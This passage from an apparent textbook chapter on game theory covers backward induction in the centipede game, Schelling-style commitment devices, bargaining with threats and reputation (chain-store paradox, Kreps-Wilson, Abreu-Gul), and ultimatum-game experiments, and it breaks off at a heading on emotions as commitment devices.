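In the harvest and lane games each player moves once. Backward induction is more controversial when players move repeatedly, because a player may then have to predict someone who has already done something unexpected. The standard example is the centipede game, from Rosenthal's article. In the version in Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or pass. These are the payoffs when there are four moves.

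| Where the game ends | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4, Bob stops because he prefers 6 to 5. At move 3, Ann therefore expects 3 from passing and stops for 4. At move 2, Bob expects 3 from passing and stops for 4. At move 1, Ann expects 1 from passing and stops for 2. Both would have done better if the game had ended at move 3 or later.

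Suppose that Ann passes at move 1 anyway. Bob was going to stop at move 2 because a rational Ann would stop at move 3, but a rational Ann was also supposed to stop at move 1. Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that Bob would be foolish to ignore this evidence. If Ann passes again at move 3, Bob can stop at move 4 and get 6, so if p is his probability that she will, passing is worth 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p to him. If p is above one third, this is more than the 4 he gets by stopping. Ann can anticipate this. If she thinks that Bob is more than one-third likely to pass, she should pass at move 1, so her passing would not have been irrational.

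Rosenthal proposed that players treat each other's later choices as risks and assign them probabilities. For illustration, he supposed that a player picks the better of two options with probability 0.5 plus 0.4 times the gain in utility, up to a maximum of 1, and that everyone knows this. Under that rule, Bob stops at move 4 with probability 0.9, Ann stops at move 3 with probability 0.78, and Bob stops at move 2 with probability of about 0.64. Passing at move 1 is then worth about 2.01 to Ann, slightly more than the 2 she gets by stopping. In Rosenthal's longer game, passing becomes more likely the earlier the move, until it is certain. He didn't expect anyone to believe the exact rule, but the example shows that small doubts about later moves can together change the choice at the start.

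### Aumann's theorem

The best-known defence of backward induction is a theorem from Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). If everyone sees all earlier moves and the players' rationality is common knowledge, play follows the backward induction path. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This knowledge must be certain and true, so a very confident belief is not enough.

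The theorem relies on what Aumann calls substantive rationality. A player is substantively rational if she would choose rationally at each of her moves, including those she knows she will never face. Material rationality is weaker and covers only the moves she actually faces. Aumann acknowledges that common knowledge of material rationality doesn't generally lead to the backward induction outcome.

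Suppose both farmers in the lane game know that he will continue and that her strategy is to refuse if he stops. He is rational, since stopping would get him 0. She is materially rational because she never has to choose. So common knowledge of material rationality is compatible with a successful threat, and ruling the threat out requires an assumption about what she would do in a situation that both know will not arise. The harvest game needs no such assumption, because if he helped, she would face the choice and not return the help, and he would know this beforehand.

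In his 1998 article, Aumann proves that material rationality is also enough in the centipede game. He asks how far play could go if everyone's rationality were common knowledge. If play could reach move 3 but no further, Bob would know at move 2 that his payoff would be 3 if he passed and 4 if he stopped, so he would stop. The same argument excludes every other end point after move 1. Aumann presents this proof as a way to avoid asking what Bob would do if Ann passed, though he also thinks the objection based on that question is unsound.

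Binmore accepts that the formal conclusions follow from their premises, but he doesn't think they are decisive. Ann's reason for stopping must include some view of what would happen if she passed, and he complains that Aumann's definition of rationality leaves this out. He points to another Nash equilibrium, in a three-move centipede game, in which Ann stops at once and Bob would pass with probability one third. With the payoffs above, passing would then be worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2 to Ann, the same as stopping, so either choice is rational for her. Like the threat equilibrium in the lane game, this equilibrium depends on what a player would do at a move that is never reached.

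### What would Bob believe?

Robert Stalnaker, whose work on counterfactuals also underlies one of the early versions of CDT, attributes the disagreement to how players would revise their beliefs. In *Belief revision in games*, Stalnaker (1998) argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both a player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising them after a surprise. Before the game, Bob is certain that Ann will stop at once. If she passes, he might treat it as a slip and still expect her to stop at move 3, or he might conclude that she tends to pass. Either policy is consistent with his initial certainty.

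Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction, which seems to contradict Aumann's theorem. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traces the conflict to two readings of the sentence "if the player were to reach this move, she would choose rationally". Aumann judges the choice by what the player knows in the actual situation, where play may never reach that move. Stalnaker judges it by what she would believe in the most similar situation where play does reach it.

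Stalnaker's reading fits better with how a causal decision theorist deliberates. If Ann's pass would cause Bob to think differently of her, his new opinion is a consequence of passing, and CDT requires her to take it into account. This is compatible with independence, which fixes Bob's strategy but not his moves. The free choice assumption therefore produces backward induction in longer games only with a further assumption about what players infer from surprises.

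*A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, by Balkenborg and Winter, identifies such an assumption for games in agent form. Each player must know that the players at later moves are rational, but need not know this about the players at earlier moves. Bob can then accept that Ann blundered at move 1 and still be sure that she will stop at move 3. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) get a similar result by distinguishing a player's plan from her behaviour. Backward induction follows if players plan optimally, expect each other to follow their plans from now on, and share full belief that everyone does both. On this view Bob can interpret Ann's pass as unintended.

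These conditions are easy to accept if the Ann of move 3 is a separate agent, as in the agent normal form, because the earlier agent's blunder is then no evidence of how she will choose. They are less convincing if one person with a lasting character makes both choices, because people normally learn about each other from what they have done.

This uncertainty doesn't help the farmer who wants to make a threat in the lane game. By the time she has to choose, her neighbour has made his only move, so nothing she might infer about his rationality affects her payoffs. The dispute matters more when someone will face further opponents after carrying out a threat at a loss, as in Selten's chain-store paradox.

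One could also doubt that a theory of rational play has to describe moves nobody reaches. In *Rational play in games*, Bonanno (2021) asks what it means to assign a strategy to a player who never gets to move. In the lane game, "she refuses if he stops" could describe her plan, what she would really do, or only what he expects her to do. Bonanno instead drops strategies and models only the actual play and the beliefs of the players who make choices. If the first mover believes that stopping will leave him with no lane, continuing is rational for him, even if his belief is false and he never finds out.

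### Treating a choice as a fact about the world

Aumann's framework raises a different worry about free choice. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that a state in this framework can contain complete information about every player's strategy, including that of the player who is still deliberating. If the state already specifies what she does, she appears to have nothing left to decide.

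Aumann (1987) had already answered this for games in which players choose simultaneously. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, he says that the model describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer. The observer doesn't know what the players will choose, so he has to treat their choices as uncertain. The players can still choose whatever they want. Each player also has to take the observer's viewpoint, because the others are uncertain about her and she needs to work out what they will expect. This answer leaves the players' choices open without requiring those choices to be uncaused.

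He also considers how a player's own choice could help her guess what the others will do. He answers that she learns from the information that leads to her choice, not from the choice itself. One of his examples is the game of chicken, in which each player can give way or press on. Each gets 6 if both give way and 0 if both press on. If only one presses on, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2.

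Suppose a referee picks one of the three outcomes other than a collision, each with probability one third, and tells each player only her own instruction. A player told to give way knows that the other is equally likely to have received either instruction. Giving way is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 to her, and pressing on is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 0 = 3.5, so she gives way. A player told to press on knows that the other will give way, so she gets 7 by pressing on and would get only 6 by giving way. Aumann calls this a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Each player here gets 5 on average.

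Independence matters when she evaluates disobeying her instruction. Under this arrangement, everyone who presses on meets someone who gives way. If she used that correlation to evaluate pressing on, she would value it at 7 and disobey. Aumann instead has her keep the probabilities that her instruction supports, because she has received that instruction whatever she does next.

For the same reason, Aumann's model does not support cooperation between twins in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if their choices match in every state, both defect if they are rational by his definition.

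## How can a player who will be free later bind himself now?

The orthodox answer is that he must use a commitment device to change the choice he will face later. He can remove the tempting alternative beforehand or attach a penalty to it, so that carrying out his threat becomes his best option. Schelling gave the classic account of how people do this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

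Removing an option or attaching a penalty to it leaves all three parts of the free choice assumption in place. Openness covers only the available acts, so removing an option means that fewer acts are open. A penalty lowers the value of an act but keeps it available. The agent still chooses freely among the remaining acts and considers only their consequences.

### Why fewer options can be worth more

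An extra option can hurt a player in a game, because other players respond to the options they think she has. Someone deciding alone could just ignore it. Slantchev (2014) illustrates this in *National Security Strategy* with a crisis in which two states each decide whether to escalate without seeing the other's choice. Both get −5 if both escalate and 0 if neither does. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most reasonable, each state escalates with probability 20 per cent and has an expected payoff of −0.2. But if the second state first visibly destroys its own means of backing down, the first knows it will get −5 if it escalates and −1 if it doesn't, so it gives way and the second state gets 1.

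In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay only $16,000. Saying that he won't go higher is useless if the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. He can now truthfully tell the seller that he won't pay more, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

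### The lane game with a penalty

The second mover in the lane game can use the same method. Suppose she arranges to pay a penalty if she maintains the lane alone after her neighbour stops. A penalty of c lowers the value of maintaining the lane from 2 to 2 − c. Refusing is still worth 0, so it is her best reply only if c is greater than 2.

| Penalty | Her payoff if he stops and she maintains | Her payoff if he stops and she refuses | What happens | First mover | Second mover |
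|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | He stops, she maintains | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | He stops, she maintains | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | He continues | 2 | 3 |

A penalty of 1.5 is worse for her than none, since she gives in anyway and then pays it. If her neighbour responds as expected, a penalty of 2.5 gets her 3 instead of 2 and she never pays it, so setting it up is worth up to 1 to her. If he stops regardless, perhaps because he hasn't heard about the penalty, she gets 0 instead of 2. Even if the penalty costs nothing to arrange, it is worth having only if the chance that he stops regardless is below one in three.

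The penalty also has to be conditional. If she sold her tools, her neighbour would lose her half of the shared work whether or not he kept his side of the arrangement. Schelling makes the same point about deterrent threats in general. A threatener has to bind herself to a response that depends on what the other person does, which is harder than committing to a single act.

In the harvest game, the second mover needs to face a penalty, c, for not returning the help. Keeping her day to herself is then worth 3 − c, and returning the help is worth 2, so she does better by returning it whenever the penalty is above 1. Her neighbour can then safely help her. The payoffs rise from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2, so both farmers want the penalty. Schelling compares it to a corporation's "right" to be sued, which looks like a burden but allows the corporation to borrow money and sign contracts.

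In the harvest game, the first mover can be trusted to hold the penalty himself, because releasing the second mover after he has helped would cut his payoff from 3 to 0. In the lane game he would release her at once, because after he has stopped he gets 3 if she maintains the lane and 0 if she refuses. A third party isn't entirely safe either. He collects nothing if she refuses, so the farmers could offer him a small sum to cancel the penalty, and both farmers would be better off. If the first mover foresees this, he will stop. Schelling notes that the house buyer has the same problem, because the seller can approach the person who took the bet. It helps if the third party is hard to reach, or if there are many third parties. Schelling also imagines firms that specialise in such contracts and whose business depends on never renegotiating.

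### Delegation, reputation and silence

Few people can find someone to take such a bet, and most of Schelling's examples are more ordinary. A negotiator can act under instructions he has no authority to change. When a government negotiates under a law its legislature can't amend in time, its partners know it can't concede more than the law allows. An agent may also have different incentives from the person he represents. A motorist who threatens to sue over a minor accident may not mean it, but an insurance company has future claims to consider, so it has more reason to sue.

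Reputation can do the work of a written penalty. Union leaders who persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 an hour may lose their posts if they settle for $1.60. They have made it costly for themselves to retreat, and the employer can see this. The method requires publicity, since nobody loses face over a concession that nobody hears about. (Reputation built up over a series of opponents raises further questions, which come later.)

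A bargainer can also make himself unreachable. If he sends a final offer by messenger and can't be contacted before the deadline, the other side can't talk him out of it. People who expect a threat can use the same tactic, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't hear it. But they must become unreachable before the threatener commits herself. If she has already made an irrevocable threat, their absence only makes it more likely that both sides will suffer.

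These methods all have drawbacks. Slantchev warns that a leader used to unchecked power may not believe that Congress really constrains a president, in which case a real constraint leads to deadlock. Automatic systems, on the other hand, may act when nobody wants them to. During the Cold War, the United States kept bombers in the air that would fly to their targets in a crisis unless someone recalled them, so a failed radio link could have started a war. Under the later "fail-safe" procedure, bombers waited at set points and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This was safer, but it gave the decision back to a person who might prefer not to attack.

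A threat also needs clear terms. The first mover in the lane game could skip one repair in April and two in May, without doing anything that plainly counts as stopping. Slantchev calls this "salami tactics". Schelling's remedy is to divide the threat too, so that each small lapse brings a small, believable response. He suggests the same for promises. Two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to charity if the other does can pay in small alternating instalments, so that neither risks much at a time. By backward induction, however, whoever pays last has no reason to pay, so the other has no reason to make the payment before it, and so on back to the first, as in the centipede game. Instalments help only if the parties have some doubt about how the other will behave, or expect further dealings. The two farmers can't use them, because one harvest is over before the other begins.

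### Bargaining with and without enforced threats

Only one farmer in the lane game can benefit from making a threat. But when two people divide something, either can threaten to refuse, and the theory's predictions depend heavily on whether such threats are binding.

Nash (1953) assumed that players can bind themselves. His paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extends his earlier theory of bargaining to cases where threats matter. Each player first chooses a threat and then makes a demand, and both must carry out their threats if the demands are incompatible. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10, with utility equal to money. If disagreement leaves both with nothing, Nash's solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose Ann can threaten an act that would cost her 1 and Bob 5. Agreement would leave them 16 better off in total than if she carried out the threat, and the solution splits this gain equally.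 Ann gets −1 + 8 = 7 and Bob gets −5 + 8 = 3.

The threat is worth 2 to Ann only because she would have to carry it out. If she were free to choose after the talks failed, she would not give up 1 just to hurt Bob. Bob would expect this, so the division would go back to 5 each. Abreu and Pearce (2015) say in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcement is much less of a problem in repeated games where the players can sign contracts.

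Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model has no such enforcement. The players take turns making offers, and the other player can refuse and make a counter-offer in the next round. Both lose by waiting, so a player refuses only if what she expects later is worth more to her, even after the delay, than the present offer. As *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains, the proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting and waiting.

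Suppose two players take turns proposing how to split 10, which loses a tenth of its value to each of them with every round. Let x be what a proposer gets. A player who refuses will be the proposer next round, when x is worth 0.9x in today's terms, so today's proposer must offer her 0.9x. The two shares add up to 10, so x + 0.9x = 10, which gives the proposer about 5.26 and the other player about 4.74. She might announce that she will refuse anything below 6, but when the offer of 4.74 arrives, refusing it would gain her nothing. She would refuse an offer of 4 with or without an announcement, because waiting is worth more to her.

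### When both sides try to commit

If one bargainer can gain by binding himself, so can the other, and they may bind themselves to demands that can't both be met. Schelling illustrates this with two people who negotiate by letter and whose offers become final when signed. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, even though both wanted one.

Vincent Crawford published a formal model of the problem in 1982. Two bargainers announce demands, and if these are incompatible, each privately learns how much he would lose by backing down. They then decide simultaneously whether to stand firm. Dutta (2011) reports in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* that Crawford showed disagreement can occur, and that when a large loss from backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of it. This is because a large demand is tempting when the other side will probably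 lose little by backing down, but occasionally both sides will find that they would lose too much by doing so.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen's 2008 model is easier to work through. Each player can try to commit before the negotiation starts, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. Suppose that Ann and Bob are again dividing 10 and that anyone who tries to commit demands all of it. If only one attempt succeeds, the other player accepts, since refusing would also yield nothing. If neither succeeds, they take 5 each, and if both succeed, they get nothing. With q = 0.5, the expected payoffs (Ann's first) are as follows.

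| | Bob stays flexible | Bob tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2.5, 7.5 |
| Ann tries to commit | 7.5, 2.5 | 3.75, 3.75 |

Ann and Bob each do better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. So both try, and the chance of an impasse is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each would have got 5 if neither had been able to commit.

More reliable commitments make this worse. With q = 0.9, the chance of an impasse is 81 per cent, and each player expects only 0.95. Ann still prefers to try, because staying flexible while Bob tries would get her 0.5. The incentive disappears only when commitments never fail. If Bob is certain to succeed, Ann gets nothing whether she tries or not, so even a tiny cost of trying deters her. There is then an equilibrium in which one player takes everything without an impasse, and another in which both randomise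 and an impasse is likely.

Commitments in real negotiations often weaken with time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random, after which a player can commit again. The players begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses. The sooner commitments tend to lapse, the more equal the final terms are.

In laboratory experiments, people have bargained less aggressively than these models predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen 2025) reports an experiment in which a proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. In one version, only the responder could commit beforehand to a minimum share. A self-interested responder should have demanded 10, but most asked for about half or slightly more. When both could commit, both tended to commit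 to an even split, and by the later rounds almost no money was lost to disagreement, while a significant amount still was in the game without commitments. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the results. The experiment doesn't directly test the prediction that unreliable commitments lead both sides to overreach, because its commitments never failed, but it suggests that a familiar standard such as an even split can keep two committed bargainers out of deadlock.

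### When the commitment is hard to see

A commitment influences another player only if he knows about it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even the slightest noise in what the other player observes can destroy the advantage of committing altogether.

In the lane game, suppose that the penalty costs the second mover 0.1 to set up, and that her neighbour receives a report on whether she has done so, which is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If he is certain that she has set it up, he will treat any report to the contrary as an error and keep sharing the upkeep. But then she can save 0.1 by not setting it up, so there is no equilibrium in which she is certain to do it. In the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises, she doesn't set it up and he stops sharing the upkeep. The argument depends on independence, meaning that she holds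 fixed how he responds to reports when she considers saving the 0.1.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players randomise. In the lane game, there is an equilibrium in which she sets up the penalty 98 per cent of the time. Her neighbour continues if the report says that it is in place, and stops about 10 per cent of the time if the report says that it isn't. That small risk is just enough to make the penalty worth its cost. Her expected payoff is about 2.90, almost exactly what she would get if he could see the penalty perfectly.

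Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions with students. A leader chose between two moves, one of which, the committing move, would earn him more if the follower recognised it and adapted. The follower saw a signal of his choice that was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one version and 10 per cent in the other. Each version had twenty leaders, who played five rounds against different opponents. The number who chose the committing move rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last with 1 per cent noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10 per cent noise. The higher noise discouraged leaders at first, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but with experience more of them moved towards the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defended.

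The theoretical dispute is less settled than this experiment might suggest. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that, except with special payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a little noise. But *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000) finds that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes it tries in Bagwell's example allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

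A similar problem arises if observation is accurate but costs something. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader gives the players the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't observe him at all. A farmer who is sure that the penalty exists won't pay to check, and if he won't check, she needn't set it up. Bounded rationality restores the value of commitment, and so does the model in Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy.

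### Promises by governments

Governments face the same difficulty when they announce policies, as Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Economists now call this difficulty time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one today but the planner will have reason to depart from it later, even if nothing unexpected happens.

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples resembles the lane game. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, building the defences is the better policy. People expect this, so they build anyway. Their inflation example is closer to the harvest game. A government promises to keep prices stable, and workers and firms agree on wages. The government could then raise employment for a while with unexpected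 inflation. If workers and firms foresee this, they set higher wages from the start, and the country ends up with more inflation but no more jobs. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to change. Many countries have since used delegation, one of Schelling's methods, by giving an independent central bank control of monetary policy.

### A threat with no device behind it

Schelling observed that there is no simple, universal way for people or nations to commit themselves. Whether someone can commit herself depends on the laws, agents and audiences around her. Gauthier's retiring farmer no longer has an audience she cares about. If she also can't sign an enforceable contract, then on the orthodox account she has no reason to return the help, however much she would have gained from being believed.

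The same is true of a threat. Without a penalty, the second mover in the lane game should give in once her neighbour has stopped. If she has set up a penalty of 2.5, the penalty is her reason to refuse, and she would have the same reason if she had acquired it by accident and never threatened anybody. If the person holding the penalty cancels it after her neighbour has stopped, she should mend the lane.

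## What follows if some people do carry out costly threats?

Backward induction rules out the threat in the lane game because the first mover is sure that the second mover will do whatever gives her the highest payoff. But some people do refuse even when it leaves them worse off. Economists' standard way of including them is to suppose that each player has a "type" that only that player knows. Most types care only about the payoffs in the table and choose freely at the point of action. A few always carry out their threats, either because they prefer to or because they follow a fixed rule. Even when these types are very rare, they can change what everyone else does.

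### The chain-store paradox

In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 there and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

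With one town, this is much like the lane game. The chain would like to threaten a price war, but it does better to share once the competitor has entered. Backward induction gives the same answer with 20 towns, although the threat looks more sensible there because a price war in the first town might frighten off the other 19 competitors. In the last town there is nobody left to frighten, so the chain shares. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened earlier, so a price war in town 19 gains the chain nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The chain earns 20 × 2 = 40. It would have earned 91 if the first 17 competitors had stayed out and only the last three had entered.

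Selten accepted the logic but said he would try deterrence if he were in the chain's place. In his experience, mathematically trained people also accepted that the argument was valid but refused to act on it. His 1974 working paper of the same name had already suggested that explaining such behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out a strange consequence of the argument. Even if the chain has started a price war in every town so far, the next competitor should still be certain that it will share, because by assumption nothing the chain has done is evidence about what it will do next. If competitors are even slightly unsure of the chain's motives at the start, its past behaviour can affect their predictions.

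### A two-town example

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, model a doubt of this kind. In a small version of their model, an incumbent faces two entrants in turn, and the second sees what happened to the first. The incumbent is probably ordinary but has a 10 per cent chance of being tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way.

| What happens in a town | Entrant | Ordinary incumbent | Tough incumbent |
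|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent gives way | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

In the second town, an ordinary incumbent gives way and a tough one fights. If the second entrant thinks the incumbent is tough with probability p, entering is worth 0.5(1 − p) − 0.5p = 0.5 − p. The entrant enters if p is below one half and stays out if it is above.

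Suppose that ordinary incumbents always gave way in the first town. A fight there would show that the incumbent was tough, and the second entrant would stay out. An ordinary incumbent would then get −1 + 2 = 1 by fighting and only 0 by giving way, so it would fight. But if ordinary incumbents always fought, a fight would not show which type the incumbent was, and the second entrant's p would still be 0.1. The second entrant would enter, and the ordinary incumbent would have lost 1 for no gain.

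In equilibrium, an ordinary incumbent fights the first entrant with probability 1/9. The total chance of a fight is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Tough incumbents account for half of that, so a fight raises p to one half. The second entrant then expects the same payoff from entering as from staying out, and it stays out half the time. Fighting is therefore worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0 to an ordinary incumbent, the same as giving way.

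The first entrant still enters, because a 20 per cent chance of a fight isn't enough to deter it. If the initial chance of toughness is 30 per cent, ordinary incumbents fight three times in seven, the total chance of a fight is 60 per cent, and the first entrant stays out. The threshold for the initial chance of toughness is 25 per cent, and each extra town halves it. With more than ten towns to go, a one-in-a-thousand chance of toughness keeps the entrant out, because even an ordinary incumbent would certainly fight.

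The ordinary incumbent meets every part of the free choice assumption. It can fight or give way each time, it treats the entrants' strategies as fixed, and it fights only for the sake of later profits. Fighting changes what later entrants believe, and under CDT that change is a consequence of fighting. In the last town, the incumbent gives way because there are no later entrants to influence. Reputation doesn't help Gauthier's retiring farmer for the same reason.

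### How much depends on the choice of types

Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbent fights because its payoffs are different. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume that the incumbent always earns less in a single market by fighting than by sharing. Their entrants suspect, however, that the incumbent may be following a simple rule, such as "always fight" or "always share". As this suspicion approaches zero, so does the chance that the incumbent carries out its threat to fight, but the chance that fighting would deter entry does not.

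The doubt can be even smaller. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that reputation can matter even if every entrant knows that the incumbent is ordinary, as long as the entrants aren't sure that the others know it. Each entrant then fears that the incumbent will fight to impress the others.

These results depend on what entrants infer from a fight. In the two-town game with a two-thirds chance of toughness, there is another equilibrium in which even a tough incumbent gives way to the first entrant, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude it by requiring that fighting never makes an incumbent look weaker, which seems reasonable. Their more serious worry is that a theorist might get any result he likes by choosing the right small doubt, and that game theory offers no way to decide which doubt to choose. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated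 Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved something close to the first point for long repeated games. The prediction that threats work therefore depends on which unusual types people believe they might meet.

### Obstinate bargainers

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) apply the same idea to two people dividing something. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share and refuses anything less. Ordinary bargainers can pretend to be obstinate. If offers come often enough, a bargainer who reveals that she is ordinary has to accept her opponent's demand almost at once, as long as he may still be obstinate. The negotiation becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give in.

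Suppose that Ann and Bob are dividing 10, that each demands 7, and that delay costs each of them 10 per cent a week. Ann can concede now and get 3. Waiting a week costs her about 0.3, and she gains 4 if Bob concedes. She is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if he concedes at a rate of 0.3/4, or 7.5 per cent a week. In general, Bob's rate of concession is

r(1 − b) / (a + b − 1)

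where r is the rate at which Ann discounts the future, and a and b are the shares that Ann and Bob demand. Ann concedes at a corresponding rate that keeps Bob indifferent.

As the weeks pass, each becomes more confident that the other is obstinate, because an ordinary bargainer would probably have conceded by now. Both must become certain at the same moment. If an ordinary Bob became certain first, he would concede at once, so Ann would have stopped conceding shortly before to wait for his concession. When each starts with a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate, both become certain after about 61 weeks. An ordinary bargainer expects to get only 3, the same as if she had conceded on the first day. On average, more than 4 of the 10 is lost to delay.

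Small differences in reputation can matter a lot. If Ann's chance of being obstinate is 1 per cent and Bob's is 0.1 per cent, Bob would need about 92 weeks to convince her that he is obstinate at the same rate. For both to become certain at the same time, he has to concede immediately with a probability of 90 per cent. Ann's expected payoff, if she is ordinary, rises to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6, while an ordinary Bob still expects 3. A more patient bargainer is also in a stronger position.

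If the chance of obstinacy approaches zero on both sides at a similar rate, and obstinate types make a wide enough range of demands, the delay disappears. Each bargainer's share is then inversely proportional to their impatience, so Ann gets two thirds if Bob is twice as impatient as she is. The division in Rubinstein's model depends on patience too, but also on how quickly each side can reply to an offer, which stops mattering in Abreu and Gul's model once both can make offers frequently.

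Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in an article also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested this model in the laboratory by building obstinate types into the game. Subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts, and some made modest initial demands compatible with the obstinate types' demands. But they made aggressive demands too often and stayed in conflict longer than they should have. If people outside the laboratory do the same, pretending to be obstinate wastes even more than the model suggests.

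### Refusing money in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game provides more direct evidence of costly refusals. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. She is in a similar position to the second mover in the lane game after her neighbour has stopped. If she cares only about money, she should accept any positive offer, and the proposer should offer almost nothing.

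Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. They refused less often when the share offered or the total sum was larger. The 16 per cent figure understates how many people would refuse a low offer, because most proposers don't make one. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders turn down offers of 20 per cent or less.

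Even a selfish proposer should take into account that some responders refuse low offers. If half of all responders refuse an offer of 20 per cent, a proposer who makes it keeps 80 per cent of the money half the time, or 40 per cent on average. An equal split that everyone accepts gets him 50 per cent. He therefore offers more, as if the responder had announced a threat to refuse a low offer.

### Choosing beforehand or at the moment

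Experimenters collect responders' decisions in two ways. Under the direct-response method, the responder sees the offer and then answers it. Under the strategy method, she states in advance how she would answer every possible offer, and the experimenter applies her answer to the offer actually made. Comparing the two methods comes closest to testing whether people choose differently at the point of action than they do in advance.

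*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 such comparisons from many kinds of game. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. Where players could punish each other, they tended to punish more under the direct-response method. Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis found the opposite in ultimatum games, where responders were less willing to accept an offer under the strategy method. The direct comparisons deserve more weight here because the experiments in the meta-analysis also differ in other ways, but the conflict makes it hard to say which way the effect goes.

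The many null results also don't show whether people decide afresh at the point of action. People will give the same answer under both methods if they decide afresh with the same preferences, or if they settle on a plan early and never reconsider it. Only a difference between the methods would show that something changes when the moment arrives.

Even a difference in behaviour between the strategy method and the direct-response method would need careful interpretation. Chen and Schonger note in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that the two methods are equivalent in terms of money but not necessarily in terms of what people care about. Suppose a responder likes to think of herself as someone who would refuse an insulting offer, and that merely planning to refuse is worth 0.5 to her. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an offer of 2, planning to refuse it costs her 0.2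 on average, so she does. Under the direct-response method, refusing the same offer costs her the full 2, so she accepts. Her choices differ even though she acts on the same preferences both times.

The time between the offer and the answer may matter more. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel report in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011) that responders accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they answered immediately, but 60 to 80 per cent after a delay of about ten minutes.

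### Emotions as commitment devices

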